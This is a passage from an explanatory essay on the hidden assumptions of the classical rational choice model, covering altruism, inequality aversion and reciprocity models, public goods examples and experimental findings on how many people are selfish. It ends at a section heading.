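# Hidden assumptions of the classical rational choice model: self-interest, goods-only utility, given tastes and consumer sovereignty

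## The textbook model of choice and four assumptions behind it

The rational choice model is the standard account of decision-making in economics, and political scientists and sociologists use it too. In the model, a person ranks the options from best to worst and chooses the highest-ranked one available. The ranking must satisfy two rationality axioms. The person can compare any two options (completeness), and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C (transitivity). The axioms do not restrict what the person aims for.

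An economist who wants to predict how much a household will give to charity, or whether voters will accept a fuel tax, must therefore make assumptions about what the ranking contains. Textbook economics adds four background assumptions: people care only about what happens to themselves; only goods, services and leisure give them utility; their tastes are given; and each person is the judge of their own good. In *Social Preferences, Homo Economicus and Zoon Politikon*, Bowles and Gintis (2006) observe that economists commonly treat such assumptions as integral to the rational choice approach, although the axioms do not entail them.

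### Preferences and the two axioms

A preference is a comparison between options, and in economics that comparison takes in everything that matters to the person choosing. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman shows how this differs from ordinary speech, using the example of a woman who has promised to babysit. Her friends might say that she preferred to go out but stayed home because of the promise, while an economist would say that she preferred to stay home. The economist's ranking already includes promises, duties and grudges, and leaves out only her beliefs and the limits on what she can do.

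Write x ≿ y for "the person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them". For all options x, y and z:

- Completeness: x ≿ y, or y ≿ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z.

The usual argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose Ines prefers a pear to a quince, a quince to a fig, and a fig to a pear. She starts with a fig. She should be willing to pay a small fee to swap it for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for a fig. If she makes all three trades, she ends up with the fig she started with and has paid three fees.

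Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Hausman sees nothing irrational in being unable to rank two options. He thinks the theory applies only where people can compare their options, since a person who cannot compare two things cannot choose between them for a reason. He defends transitivity more firmly. He expects that experimenters could catch almost anyone making cyclical choices if the series were long enough, but he compares these lapses to arithmetic mistakes, which do not discredit the rules of addition.

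Ines's cycle disappears if "a pear when the alternative is a fig" and "a pear when the alternative is a quince" count as two different options. Redescribing options this way can make any set of choices consistent with transitivity, so transitivity rules nothing out until someone decides which differences between options count. Hausman cites the philosopher John Broome's proposal that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. That requires a view about what it is rational to want. Consumer theory has a simpler solution, because its options are bundles of goods and a pear is the same good whatever the alternative. So an assumption about the content of preferences comes in before any assumption about selfishness.

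### Utility and the consumer's problem

A utility function represents a ranking by assigning a number u(x) to each option x so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≿ y. Hausman illustrates this with a person who writes her options on lined paper, putting better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line. If she numbers the lines, with larger numbers higher up, she has a utility function. Numbering four lines 1, 2, 3 and 4 represents the same ranking as numbering them 1, 7, 50 and 1,000.

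For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity guarantee that such numbers exist. For a continuous range, economists also assume continuity, which roughly means that very small changes in an option do not cause its ranking to jump. If a buyer ranks cars by fuel efficiency and uses acceleration only to break exact ties, the buyer's preferences are complete and transitive but violate continuity.

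A person maximises utility in this sense if she ranks no feasible option above the one she takes. Utility here is not pleasure, and she need not be seeking it. The modern usage misleads people partly because nineteenth-century utilitarians used the same word for a sensation with an intensity and a duration.

Consumer theory applies this apparatus to shopping. Levin and Milgrom (2004), in *Consumer Theory*, state the consumer's problem as:

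maximise u(x) subject to p · x ≤ w

Here x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists the quantities of n goods, p lists their prices, and w is the consumer's wealth. For example, a shopper might have 100 to spend on bread at 2 a loaf and fish at 5 each, with utility equal to the number of loaves times the number of fish. Her best affordable bundle is 25 loaves and 10 fish, which gives a utility of 250. If she moved 10 of her spending from bread to fish, she would get 20 loaves and 12 fish, and her utility would fall to 240. At the best bundle, she is willing to trade loaves for fish at the market rate of five loaves for two fish. Doubling both prices and her wealth would not change her choice, because she could afford the same bundles as before.

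Levin and Milgrom list several assumptions built into this formulation: perfect information, prices the buyer cannot influence, the same price for every unit, and goods that come in any quantity. They let the modeller define a "good": it may be as broad as consumption and leisure, or as narrow as one grade of wheat in one city. That choice affects whether the model allows for generosity. If some slightly different bundle is always better, the consumer spends everything she has on the listed goods, a result called Walras' law. When the list contains nothing for other people, the model therefore excludes a gift to a neighbour. An economist can add "donations" to the list without changing the mathematics, but this changes the model's account of human motives.

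### What the axioms leave open

The axioms allow a ranking that puts a stranger first. Suppose a woman can divide ten coins with someone she will never meet, and she ranks the divisions by how many coins the stranger gets. If we write her own share first, she prefers (0, 10) to (5, 5), and (5, 5) to (10, 0). She can compare any two divisions, her comparisons never run in a circle, and the number of coins the stranger gets serves as her utility function, which she maximises by giving all ten away.

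Hausman thinks the contrary impression comes from an ambiguity. Acting on one's interests can mean pursuing one's objectives, whatever they are, or pursuing one's own advantage. A parent choosing shoes for a seven-year-old acts on her preferences, but she is thinking about the child's feet. A driver who attacks another driver in a rage also acts on his preferences, even if he knows the attack will ruin him. Even Amartya Sen, whose work on motives other than self-interest is among the best known in economics, sometimes wrote as though preferring x to y meant thinking oneself better off with x.

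Consistent generosity also occurs in practice. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 economics students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student. Each student faced eight or eleven such problems, in which the price of giving the other student one point ranged from a quarter of a point to four points. Under GARP, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, if a student's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she likes A at least as well as B, she should never pick B when she could have had A with budget to spare.

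Eighteen students broke at least one of the consistency conditions, but most of the breaches would have vanished with a tiny change in one choice. Only three students were seriously inconsistent, so a well-behaved utility function could account for the choices of more than 98% of the group. The test was reasonably demanding, since 78% of simulated students who chose at random failed the eight-problem version. The test does not show whether these students' preferences would hold in a different setting, and Andreoni and Miller left the effects of anonymity and framing to later work.

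### The four assumptions in words and notation

Let zⱼ stand for everything that happens to person j: what she consumes, how long she works, what she does and why, how others treat her and what they think of her. Let xⱼ be the part of zⱼ that consists of goods, services and leisure. Let θ stand for the policy in force, meaning the taxes, fines, payments and rules. With N people, the most general utility function for person i is Uᵢ(z₁, …, z_N; θ), which the background assumptions simplify.

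1. Narrow self-interest: only what happens to i affects i's utility. Uᵢ(z₁, …, z_N; θ) = uᵢ(zᵢ; θ).
2. Goods-only utility: of all that happens to i, only the bundle of goods, services and leisure counts. uᵢ(zᵢ; θ) = vᵢ(xᵢ; θ).
3. Given tastes: the utility function stays put when policy changes. vᵢ(xᵢ; θ) = vᵢ(xᵢ; θ′) for any two policies θ and θ′, so that one function vᵢ(xᵢ) serves for both.
4. Consumer sovereignty: the ranking that explains i's choices also measures i's good. If Wᵢ is that measure, then Wᵢ(x) ≥ Wᵢ(y) exactly when vᵢ(x) ≥ vᵢ(y).

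Economists can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the others. A father who cares only about his own dinner and how much food his son gets violates narrow self-interest, but his utility still depends only on quantities of goods. Someone who would feel ashamed of cheating even if nobody found out violates the goods-only assumption, because shame is not a good or a service. She can still be narrowly self-interested, since she is the one who feels the shame.

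Gintis (2000), in *Beyond Homo economicus*, points out that most charitable giving is not anonymous, and that a selfish person may give to earn a good reputation that will help her later with neighbours and coworkers. If she values the reputation only for the goods it brings, her giving fits both the self-interest and goods-only utility assumptions. If she enjoys being well thought of for its own sake, the goods-only assumption fails.

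Much of the experimental literature does not separate the assumption of self-interest from the assumption that utility depends only on goods. In *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) write πᵢ for a person's material payoff, usually money, and contrast Uᵢ(πᵢ) with Uᵢ(πᵢ, πⱼ), which also includes someone else's payoff. Uᵢ(πᵢ) excludes both concern for others and non-material motives, so a person who departs from it may be violating either assumption. For this reason, Fehr and Charness, who conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority, treat concerns about self-image and social image separately.

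The third assumption, given tastes, is weaker than it first appears because it concerns only how a person ranks consequences. A shopper who gives up strawberry ice cream after reading about a food-poisoning outbreak may have wanted to avoid illness all along, in which case only her beliefs changed. The assumption lets an economist attribute the whole effect of a new tax or subsidy to prices and incomes, because the policy changes p and w but not vᵢ.

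Unlike the other three assumptions, consumer sovereignty is a claim about value. Two economists could agree on every prediction of a person's behaviour but disagree about whether getting what she chose was good for her. Most welfare economics nevertheless starts from this assumption. Hausman describes the field's objective as helping people move up their own preference rankings. The term also has a second sense, in which consumers' preferences are the standard for what an economy should produce.

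### Competing lists

There is no agreed list of these assumptions. In 2000 Gintis described *Homo economicus*, the standard nickname for the textbook agent, by five traits, but a few years later, in the chapter with Bowles, he named three assumptions. Hausman lists further conditions that economists usually leave implicit, and self-interest is not among them.

| | Gintis | Bowles and Gintis | Hausman |
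|---|---|---|---|
| Whose outcomes count | one's own, or more broadly the family's | one's own | no restriction |
| What counts | goods and services; social interaction matters only through final consumption and wealth | goods and services; the social process does not matter | no restriction |
| Where tastes come from | outside the choice situation, already determinate | unchanging, or shaped only from outside the social system under study | stable, and fixed before the person chooses |
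| Further conditions | consistent time preference | none | independence of context and of irrelevant alternatives; people choose what they rank highest |

Some of the differences are only in how the assumptions are grouped. Gintis separates preferences over goods from the outcome-oriented attitude, while the later chapter combines them into one assumption, that preferences are "outcome-regarding". Other differences matter more. A model in which people care about their families predicts that they will leave bequests and pay school fees, which narrow self-interest excludes, so Gintis's looser sense of "self-interested" is easier to reconcile with the evidence. Consistent time preference concerns how people weigh the present against the future. It bears more on saving and addiction than on what people owe one another, which may be why Bowles and Gintis could leave it out.

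None of the three lists includes consumer sovereignty, presumably because all three describe how people choose. The assumption appears in discussions of policy, where it often includes the assumption of given tastes. *The evolution of preferences* (Norton, Costanza and Bishop, 1998) defines consumer sovereignty as the assumption that tastes are givens and that the economic problem is to satisfy them optimally. It distinguishes two ideas in this definition. Preferences are "given" if the analyst accepts them at face value as showing what is good for the person, and "fixed" if they do not change over time.

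The terms are awkward because what Norton and colleagues call "fixed" is close to what most economists mean by given tastes, while their "given" is consumer sovereignty in the sense of the fourth assumption. But the distinction is a good one, since a government could accept that advertising changes what people want and still defer to their current wants. It could also think tastes never change and still judge some of them bad for the people who have them.

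Gintis notes that neoclassical economists prefer the term "rational actor" to *Homo economicus*, but he avoids it because he sees nothing particularly rational, or irrational, about how this agent behaves. The term makes generosity look irrational, even though a preference for generosity is just one of many rankings the axioms allow.

### The river fund

Public-spirited behaviour means giving up money, time or other goods in a way that benefits a wider group. The motive does not matter, so a gift made for applause still counts. Donations, voting, honest tax returns and support for costly public policies can all qualify. A small example shows what the classical model predicts about them.

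Four residents live along a river, and each has 100. Each can give any part of it to a fund that cleans the water. Every 1 in the fund produces benefits worth 0.4 to each of the four, whoever paid. The clean river is therefore a public good, one that everyone in the group enjoys whether or not they contributed. The residents decide once, at the same time and in private, so nobody can earn a reputation or a return favour. If gᵢ is resident i's gift, her payoff is:

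πᵢ = 100 − gᵢ + 0.4(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

If she gives 1, she gets 0.4 back, so she loses a net 0.6. The four together receive 1.6, so the group gains a net 0.6. Neither figure depends on what the others do. The table shows the payoffs when each resident gives either everything or nothing.

| Residents who give 100 | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 400 |
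| 1 | 40 | 140 | 460 |
| 2 | 80 | 180 | 520 |
| 3 | 120 | 220 | 580 |
| 4 | 160 | – | 640 |

A resident ends up 60 richer by keeping her 100 than by giving it, whatever her neighbours choose. If her utility rises with her own payoff and depends on nothing else, she gives nothing. The classical model therefore predicts that all four residents give nothing and finish with 100 each, although each would have had 160 if all had given their 100.

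Experimenters call this structure a linear public goods game. In a typical session, as Bowles and Gintis describe it, four anonymous strangers receive twenty points each and make the choice over about ten rounds. With four residents, individual and group interests conflict only if the return to each resident is between 0.25 and 1. Below 0.25, even the group would lose by contributing, and above 1, a selfish resident would give all she had.

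The prediction that a resident gives zero requires two assumptions besides completeness and transitivity. Narrow self-interest excludes the 0.4 each neighbour receives from her utility, and goods-only utility excludes any satisfaction from having done her part. A resident who ranks outcomes by the group's total also has complete and transitive preferences, but she gives her entire 100.

The assumption of given tastes matters once policy changes. Suppose a regional government refunds 0.5 of every 1 that a resident gives. Her net cost falls to 0.1, and the predicted gift is still zero. With a refund of 0.7, she gains 0.1 for every 1 she gives, and the predicted gift jumps to 100. If tastes are given, being paid to give does not change how she feels about giving, so the refund affects her choice only by changing her net cost.

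Economists use the assumption of consumer sovereignty to evaluate the outcome, not to predict the gifts. They call the outcome a failure because every resident, by her own ranking, would be better off with 160 than with 100.

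## Narrow self-interest and models of concern for others

The classical model predicts that the river residents will keep their money because it assumes each wants only a higher payoff for herself. A resident who gives away her whole 100 may still have a consistent ranking, and giving may even make her happier than keeping the money would. Disputes about whether people are "really" selfish often confuse wanting only a higher payoff for oneself with having consistent preferences or doing what makes one happier.

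### Three claims about self-interest

Economists may mean at least three different things when they say that people pursue their own interests:

1. People maximise something. Their choices fit a complete and transitive ranking, whatever it contains.
2. People maximise their own welfare. They choose what they expect to make their own lives go best.
3. People care only about their own material payoff, which in experiments usually means money.

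Suppose a retired teacher pays a former pupil's exam fee. If she expects free bookkeeping in return, her choice fits all three claims: she cares only about her own material payoff, she maximises her own welfare, and she acts on a ranking of her options. If she expects nothing back but would be delighted to see the pupil pass, she cares about more than her own material payoff, though she may still be maximising her own welfare. If she will never learn the result and pays only because she thinks she ought to, she may be giving up some of her own welfare, and we can say only that she acts on a ranking.

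Amartya Sen drew a similar distinction in 1977. *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) lists his three types of motivation as narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. The teacher who would enjoy the pupil's success acts from sympathy, because her own welfare depends on how the pupil fares. The teacher who pays out of duty acts from commitment. Even the sympathetic teacher is not narrowly self-interested, since her utility changes with what happens to the pupil.

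In *Interdependent Preferences and Reciprocity*, Sobel (2005) grants that all maximising behaviour is, in a clear sense, selfish. He therefore reserves the term "selfish preferences" for preferences that do not depend directly on what other people consume. If "selfish" covered everyone who acts on their preferences, it would include a person who gives away all she has, and calling people selfish would not help predict what they will give.

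### Becker's altruist

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, dropped narrow self-interest and kept the rest of consumer theory. He let one person's utility depend on another's consumption as well as her own:

Uᵢ = Uᵢ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If i can pass money to j at no cost, and cares enough about j to do so, she in effect divides their pooled income:

xᵢ + xⱼ = Iᵢ + Iⱼ

Here Iᵢ and Iⱼ are their incomes. She gives until one more unit of money is worth as much to her in j's hands as in her own.

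For example, Rosa has an income of 100 and her brother Emil has 20. Suppose her utility is his consumption multiplied by the square of her own. She would then divide their combined 120 into 80 for herself and 40 for Emil, so she gives him 20. If the government taxes Rosa 10 and pays it to Emil, she cuts her gift to 10, and they still end up with 80 and 40. A compulsory transfer changes their consumption only if it exceeds the 20 she would have given without it.

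Becker applied the same reasoning to charity, treating a donor and the people she helps as a "synthetic family". His model implies that donors give less when recipients' incomes rise. A model that only adds "donations" to the donor's list of goods does not imply this, because the donor's utility does not depend on recipients' incomes.

Altruism can also change how selfish people behave. Suppose Emil, who cares only about himself, can do something that costs him 6 and raises Rosa's income by 15. Their joint income rises to 129, which Rosa divides so that she has 86 and Emil has 43. Emil ends up 3 better off, so he does it. Becker called this result the "rotten kid" theorem. Bergstrom (2005) states in *The Rotten Kid Theorem* that if the head of a household cares about the other members and gives money to all of them, each member, however selfish, does best by maximising the family's total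 income.

The order of events matters, because if Rosa had fixed her gift at 20 in advance, Emil would have lost 6 and gained nothing. But where the theorem holds, an observer who sees everyone in a group acting for the common benefit cannot infer that they all care about one another.

### How much altruism the river fund needs

Suppose a resident values each neighbour's payoff at a fraction a of her own:

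Uᵢ = πᵢ + a × (the sum of the other three payoffs)

With a = 0 she is the classical resident, and with a = 1 she ranks outcomes by the group's total. A gift of 1 pays 0.4 to her and 0.4 to each of three neighbours, and she values the neighbours' gains at 1.2a. She therefore gives if 0.4 + 1.2a > 1, or a > 0.5, which means a neighbour's money must be worth more than half as much to her as her own. Many people who care about their neighbours would not value their neighbours' money that highly.

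A subsidy makes the requirement much weaker. If the regional government refunds half of each gift, and the resident ignores the cost to taxpayers elsewhere, she gives when 0.9 + 1.2a exceeds 1, so a weight of about 0.09 is enough. The refund has no effect in the classical model, but it could move mildly altruistic residents from giving nothing to giving everything.

This altruist gains the same from each unit of money she contributes, whether her neighbours give all their money or none of it. She should therefore keep contributing even when everyone around her has stopped.

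### Four standard experiments

To exclude reputation and return favours as motives, experimenters have strangers interact once, anonymously and for real money.

In a dictator experiment, one person divides a sum of money between herself and a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator would keep everything, but Fehr and Charness put the average transfer at around 20%.

In an ultimatum experiment, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, collected results from several countries and found that roughly 60 to 80% of offers were between 40 and 50% of the sum, and only 3% were below 20%. A generous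 offer could come from a selfish proposer who fears rejection. Rejections are harder to reconcile with selfishness, because the responder gives up money and will not meet the proposer again.

In the trust experiment, one person can send money to another. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the recipient may return some of it. If the multiplier is three and the sender passes on 10, the recipient gets 30 and could return 15, leaving both better off. A selfish recipient would return nothing, and a sender who expected that would keep the 10. In practice, recipients commonly send something back. Similarly, in a labour version of the experiment, "workers" who get a higher wage commonly supply more than the minimum effort, at a cost to themselves.

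Public goods experiments have the same structure as the river fund. In *In Search of Homo Economicus*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report that students typically contribute 40 to 60% on average. In experiments with several rounds, however, Fehr and Schmidt found that an average of 73% of participants across many studies gave nothing in the final round.

Becker's model of altruism explains the gifts in the dictator game but not the rejections in the ultimatum game. Someone who rejects an offer of 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deprive the other person of 8, which an altruist would never do.

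### Inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones with less. With n people, they write the utility of person i as:

Uᵢ = πᵢ − [A/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(πⱼ − πᵢ, 0) − [B/(n − 1)] Σⱼ max(πᵢ − πⱼ, 0)

(A and B replace their α and β, which Fehr and Charness use differently.) The middle term adds up how far i is behind each of the others, and the last term how far she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that A is at least as large as B and that B is between 0 and 1. At B = 1, a person who is ahead would be willing to throw money away just to reduce her lead, which they consider implausible.

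In the ultimatum experiment, a responder who is offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − A(1 − 2s) if she accepts and 0 if she rejects. She therefore rejects any share below A/(1 + 2A). The lowest share she accepts is a third of the money when A = 1 and a quarter when A = 0.5.

Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of A and B across the population that reproduces the usual ultimatum results, so the good fit there is little evidence for their model. The same distribution also roughly matches behaviour in public goods experiments and in competitive markets, which is a more interesting test, though by their own account a crude one.

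For two people, Fehr and Charness use a form that covers altruism and spite as well:

- Uᵢ = (1 − α)πᵢ + απⱼ when i has less than j
- Uᵢ = (1 − β)πᵢ + βπⱼ when i has at least as much as j

The weight on the other person is α when i is behind and β when she is ahead. The table uses made-up weights to show how four types would act in two situations. In the first, a person can turn 10 for herself and 2 for the other person into 8 each. In the second, she can reject an offer of 2 for herself and 8 for the other person, leaving both with nothing.

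| Type | α (behind) | β (ahead) | Moves to 8 each | Rejects 2 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Altruistic | 0.2 | 0.4 | yes | no |
| Inequality-averse | −0.4 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| Spiteful | −0.4 | −0.4 | no | yes |

The inequality-averse person rejects the offer because accepting gives her a utility of 1.4 × 2 − 0.4 × 8 = −0.4, which is less than the zero she gets by rejecting. Only this type both gives when ahead and pays to reduce the other person's payoff when behind.

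Charness and Rabin (2002) disagreed that equality is the main concern. They proposed that people care about the group's total payoff and about whoever has least. In one of their tasks, half of the students chose 375 for themselves and 750 for another person over 400 each. They gave up 25, and ended up with less than the other person, to raise that person's payoff by 350.

Part of the disagreement seems to come from differences among the participants. Fehr and Charness report that most economics and business students preferred a larger total to a more equal division, while students of other subjects and junior bank employees tended to prefer the more equal division. This matters for costly public policies because many raise total income but distribute it unevenly.

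### Conditional cooperation

Inequality aversion makes a resident's gift to the river fund depend on what her neighbours give. Suppose the other three each give 100. If she gives nothing, she has 220 and each of them has 120. Every 1 she gives costs her a net 0.6 and reduces her lead over each neighbour by 1, which is worth B to her, so she gives everything if B exceeds 0.6.

Now suppose one of the neighbours is selfish and keeps his 100. If she and the other two give everything, they have 120 each and he has 220. By holding back 1, she saves 0.6 and comes 1 closer to the free rider, which adds A/3 to her utility. She also moves 1 ahead of each of the two remaining givers, which lowers her utility by 2B/3. Because B is below 1 and no larger than A, holding back always leaves her better off. The same is true for the other two givers, and Fehr and Schmidt prove that the only equilibrium is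 for all four to give nothing.

Economists call people conditional cooperators if they contribute when others do and stop when others do not. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, about 40% of people dislike being ahead of others enough to contribute in a typical experiment. The chance that all four members of a randomly drawn group are like this is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. The model therefore predicts that almost every group will end up giving nothing, even though many members would have given if the others had. This fits the final rounds fairly well, although about a quarter of participants still gave something.

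Grouping cooperative people together affects how much they contribute. In an experiment described by Fehr and Charness, Gächter and Thöni (2005) first measured how cooperative each participant was and then formed groups of similar people. The groups of cooperative people contributed close to the maximum, and the groups of selfish people contributed the least.

Contributors can also sustain giving if they are able to punish. Fehr and Gächter (1996) ran an experiment with groups of four and a return of 0.4, as in the river fund. Participants played one version in which they could only contribute and another in which they could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In the final round without punishment, most gave close to nothing, but with punishment roughly 80% gave everything they had.

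In the river fund, suppose a resident can spend 0.5 to reduce someone else's payoff by 1. If the three givers each spend 20, the free rider loses 120 and all four end up with 100. He would have had 160 if he had contributed. A selfish giver would not spend the 20, because the contributions have already been made and she gets nothing back. An inequality-averse giver with B = 0.6 would spend it, provided the other two do the same and her A exceeds 1.8. Dislike of being behind, which destroys cooperation in the simple fund, can therefore support it when residents can punish free riders.

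### Reciprocity and intentions

The models so far assume that people care only about who gets what. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) showed that the alternatives available to the proposer also matter. In their experiment, proposers could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2. When the only alternative was 5 each, responders rejected this offer 44% of the time. When the proposer had no alternative, they rejected it 18% of the time. The offer's payoffs were the same in both cases, so a model based on payoffs alone cannot explain the difference. The 18% rejection rate when proposers had no choice suggests that some responders object to the outcome itself.

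Reciprocity is the tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. Rabin (1993) gave it this form:

Uᵢ = πᵢ + ρ × kⱼ × kᵢ

Here kⱼ is how kind i believes j is being, kᵢ is how kind i is to j, and ρ is the weight i puts on fairness. Both kindness terms can be negative. If i thinks j is being unkind, she raises her own utility by being unkind in return, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

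Sobel calls this intrinsic reciprocity, as distinct from instrumental reciprocity, in which a selfish person returns favours to keep a profitable relationship going. A dismissed manager who sabotages his former employer's files could have either motive. If he wants to show future employers that he retaliates when mistreated, he needs people to know who did it, and he has less reason to do it as he nears retirement. If he is only repaying an insult, his age and the publicity should matter little, but it should matter whether his employer had any choice about dismissing him.

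Suppose residents can donate to clean up a river, but one resident's money sits in a trust that does not allow donations. He keeps his 100 and still enjoys the clean water. An inequality-averse neighbour resents his having more than she does and withholds her own donation. A neighbour who cares about intentions does not blame him, because he had no choice, and may go on giving.

People respond to intentions more reliably when the intentions are bad. In an experiment by Offerman (2002), responders could pay 1 to raise or lower another person's payoff by 4. After a harmful choice, 83% retaliated if the other person had made it deliberately, compared with 17% if a random device had made it. After a helpful choice, 75% rewarded the other person if the choice was deliberate and 50% if it was random, a difference that could easily be due to chance in so small an experiment.

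Reciprocity models are harder to use than models of payoffs. They often allow several equilibria, including odd ones in which a proposer makes an unfair offer knowing that the responder will reject it. They also depend on what people regard as kind, which few experimenters have measured. Perceived intentions may also be a weaker motive than inequality aversion, which tended to matter more in a representative Dutch sample (Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest, 2011).

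### How many people are selfish

To classify people by type, experimenters need many choices from each person, including some in which helping or hurting someone else costs little. Most recent estimates come from experiments in which participants choose repeatedly between an equal division and an unequal one. The unequal division puts the participant ahead in some choices and behind in others, and the cost of each choice varies. Another approach is to group people statistically by their choices, without fixing the types in advance. The table shows some of the results that Fehr and Charness compiled, in percent.

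| Sample | Altruistic | Inequality-averse | Spiteful | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 students, Austria | 34 | 12 | 3 | 49 |
| 280 students, Germany | 29 | 9 | 2 | 58 |
| 885 people, Denmark | 47 | 23 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,000 people, USA | 28 | 42 | 8 | 17 |
| 2,794 people, Germany | 13 | 65 | 14 | 5 |
| 3,691 people, Denmark (grouping procedure) | 30 | 37 | – | 33 |
| 916 people, Switzerland (grouping procedure) | 31 | 46 | – | 24 |

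In these data, students are much more selfish than the general population, which has a far larger share of inequality-averse people. This complicates the interpretation of decades of research that relied on students.

The measured share of selfish people depends on the method. It is 20% in one Danish sample and 33% in the other, probably in part because the first method counts someone as altruistic if she puts any detectable positive weight on the other person, while the grouping procedure counts people who behave *mostly* selfishly as selfish. Still, the selfish are a minority in all five general-population samples in the table.

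Most people may care about others and still not give to the river fund. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022) combined 297 estimates from 41 articles. The average weight on the other person was −0.43 for someone who is behind and 0.34 for someone who is ahead. Dictator experiments alone gave −0.27 and 0.39. The weight for someone who is ahead corresponds to B, and a resident needs a B above 0.6 to give even when all her neighbours do. A person with average weights would therefore keep her 100, and the river could stay dirty.

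### Fifteen small-scale societies

Both the students and the broader samples come from rich countries. To find out whether people elsewhere behave the same way, Henrich and colleagues worked with twelve field researchers in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Proposers in the ultimatum experiment divided a sum worth one or two days' local wages.

Average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the Lamelara, who hunt whales in Indonesia. In industrial societies the average is usually close to 44%. Responders differed just as much. More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30%, yet responders rejected only one offer out of 21, which is close to what the classical model predicts. The Aché of Paraguay also rejected no offers, but almost all of their proposers offered more than 40%, so fear of rejection cannot easily explain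 their generosity. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where accepting a large gift puts the recipient under an obligation to the giver, responders rejected offers of more than half about as often as low ones.

The public goods results varied too. The Machiguenga contributed an average of 22%, and none gave everything. The Orma of Kenya contributed 58%. They named the experiment after *harambee*, the local practice of collecting money for schools and roads, and seem to have acted as they would at a real collection.

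Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies by how much people rely on markets and by how much they gain from working together. The two rankings explained 68% of the variation in average ultimatum offers, and offers were higher where markets and cooperation mattered more. The 68% figure is only approximate because there were so few societies. Age, sex and relative wealth did not help predict what individuals offered.

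No society in the study behaved as the classical model predicts. But the results also count against using any single set of weights for everyone. They suggest that what people want depends partly on how they live, which casts doubt on the assumption of given tastes.

### Objections to the laboratory evidence

The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratory experiments exaggerate how much people care about others. Participants know that a researcher is studying them, they usually play for small sums, and they are volunteers who may be unusually cooperative.

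The stakes are the easiest of these to check. Proposers in ultimatum games in Indonesia made similar offers at low stakes and when the sum was worth three months' income, and Fehr and Charness cite evidence of other-regarding behaviour at stakes of up to $10,000.

University students, the most common volunteers, appear to be more selfish than the general population. This comparison does not fully answer the objection about selection, since the members of a survey panel have also agreed to take part.

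The effect of being observed by an experimenter is uncertain. In 1994, Hoffman and colleagues hid the dictators' choices from the experimenter as well as from the recipient, and the dictators kept more. Later researchers suspected that the elaborate procedure had made participants doubt whether the recipient existed, and other experiments found only small and statistically insignificant effects. Breza, Kaur and Krishnaswamy (2019) found a clearer effect of being watched by neighbours when they offered farm workers in 183 Indian labour markets jobs below the going wage. Almost nobody accepted when other workers could see, but many more did so in private. Concern for reputation can thus produce much of what looks like solidarity, and anonymous experiments exclude this motive.

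Behaviour outside the laboratory gives mixed support. In a field experiment by Gneezy and List (2006), people hired for short jobs at $10 or $12 an hour unexpectedly received $20. They produced 27% more than other workers in the first hour and a half and 11% more in the next hour and a half, but after lunch the difference had almost disappeared. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2013) found a stronger response to bad treatment than to good. When they paid €10 an hour for a job with a projected wage of €15, output fell by 21% and stayed down, while paying €20 had little effect.

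Fehr and Charness suggest that workers in laboratory experiments reciprocate high wages mainly because the wage leaves them better off than the employer, who is a person in the same room. Workers would not naturally compare themselves with a library or a company in that way. This explanation is plausible, but it means that economists cannot apply the amount of generosity measured in a laboratory to wages or taxes.

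The most troubling results for the models come from dictator experiments in which the dictator may also take money from the recipient. List and, separately, Nicholas Bardsley found that far fewer dictators gave anything once taking was possible. Suppose a dictator gives 1 when she could have given nothing. If she ranks only final payoffs, she prefers giving 1 to giving nothing. Adding the option to take 1 might tempt her to take it, but it should not lead her to give nothing. None of the payoff-based models above can explain that switch with fixed weights. Dictators seem instead to consider what a decent person would do with the options available. Giving nothing may seem decent enough when they could have taken money, but not when it is the least generous option.

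Defenders of social preferences can reply that many dictators in these experiments took less than they could, which a selfish person would not do. They can also appeal to entitlement. Dictators keep more when they have earned the money, and they respect what recipients have earned. Cappelen and colleagues (2007) argued that a person who does not share may care about fairness but think that sharing would be unfair in that case. A dictator who can take from the recipient may well think that each of them is entitled to the money they already have.

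This problem affects the estimates of how many people are selfish less than it affects the 20% average gift, because the estimates rest on many choices at different prices. Carpenter and Robbett (2022) gave participants 45 such choices, many of which let them pay to reduce the other person's payoff. They also tested whether participants became more selfish when they had an excuse to ignore the consequences for the other person, and the estimated weights did not change significantly.

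## Goods-only utility and motives attached to the act itself

Players in dictator games who stop giving when they are also allowed to take money seem to care what kind of act they are performing, as well as who ends up with how much. Goods-only utility excludes that concern, along with many that are unrelated to other people's welfare. Even someone who cares only about herself may want a clear conscience, her colleagues' respect or a fair hearing. Elizabeth Anderson (2000), in *Beyond Homo Economicus: New Developments in Theories of Social Norms*, points out that some people refuse charity out of pride, even when the refusal ruins them. Utility based only on goods would not explain that refusal.

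### What counts as a good

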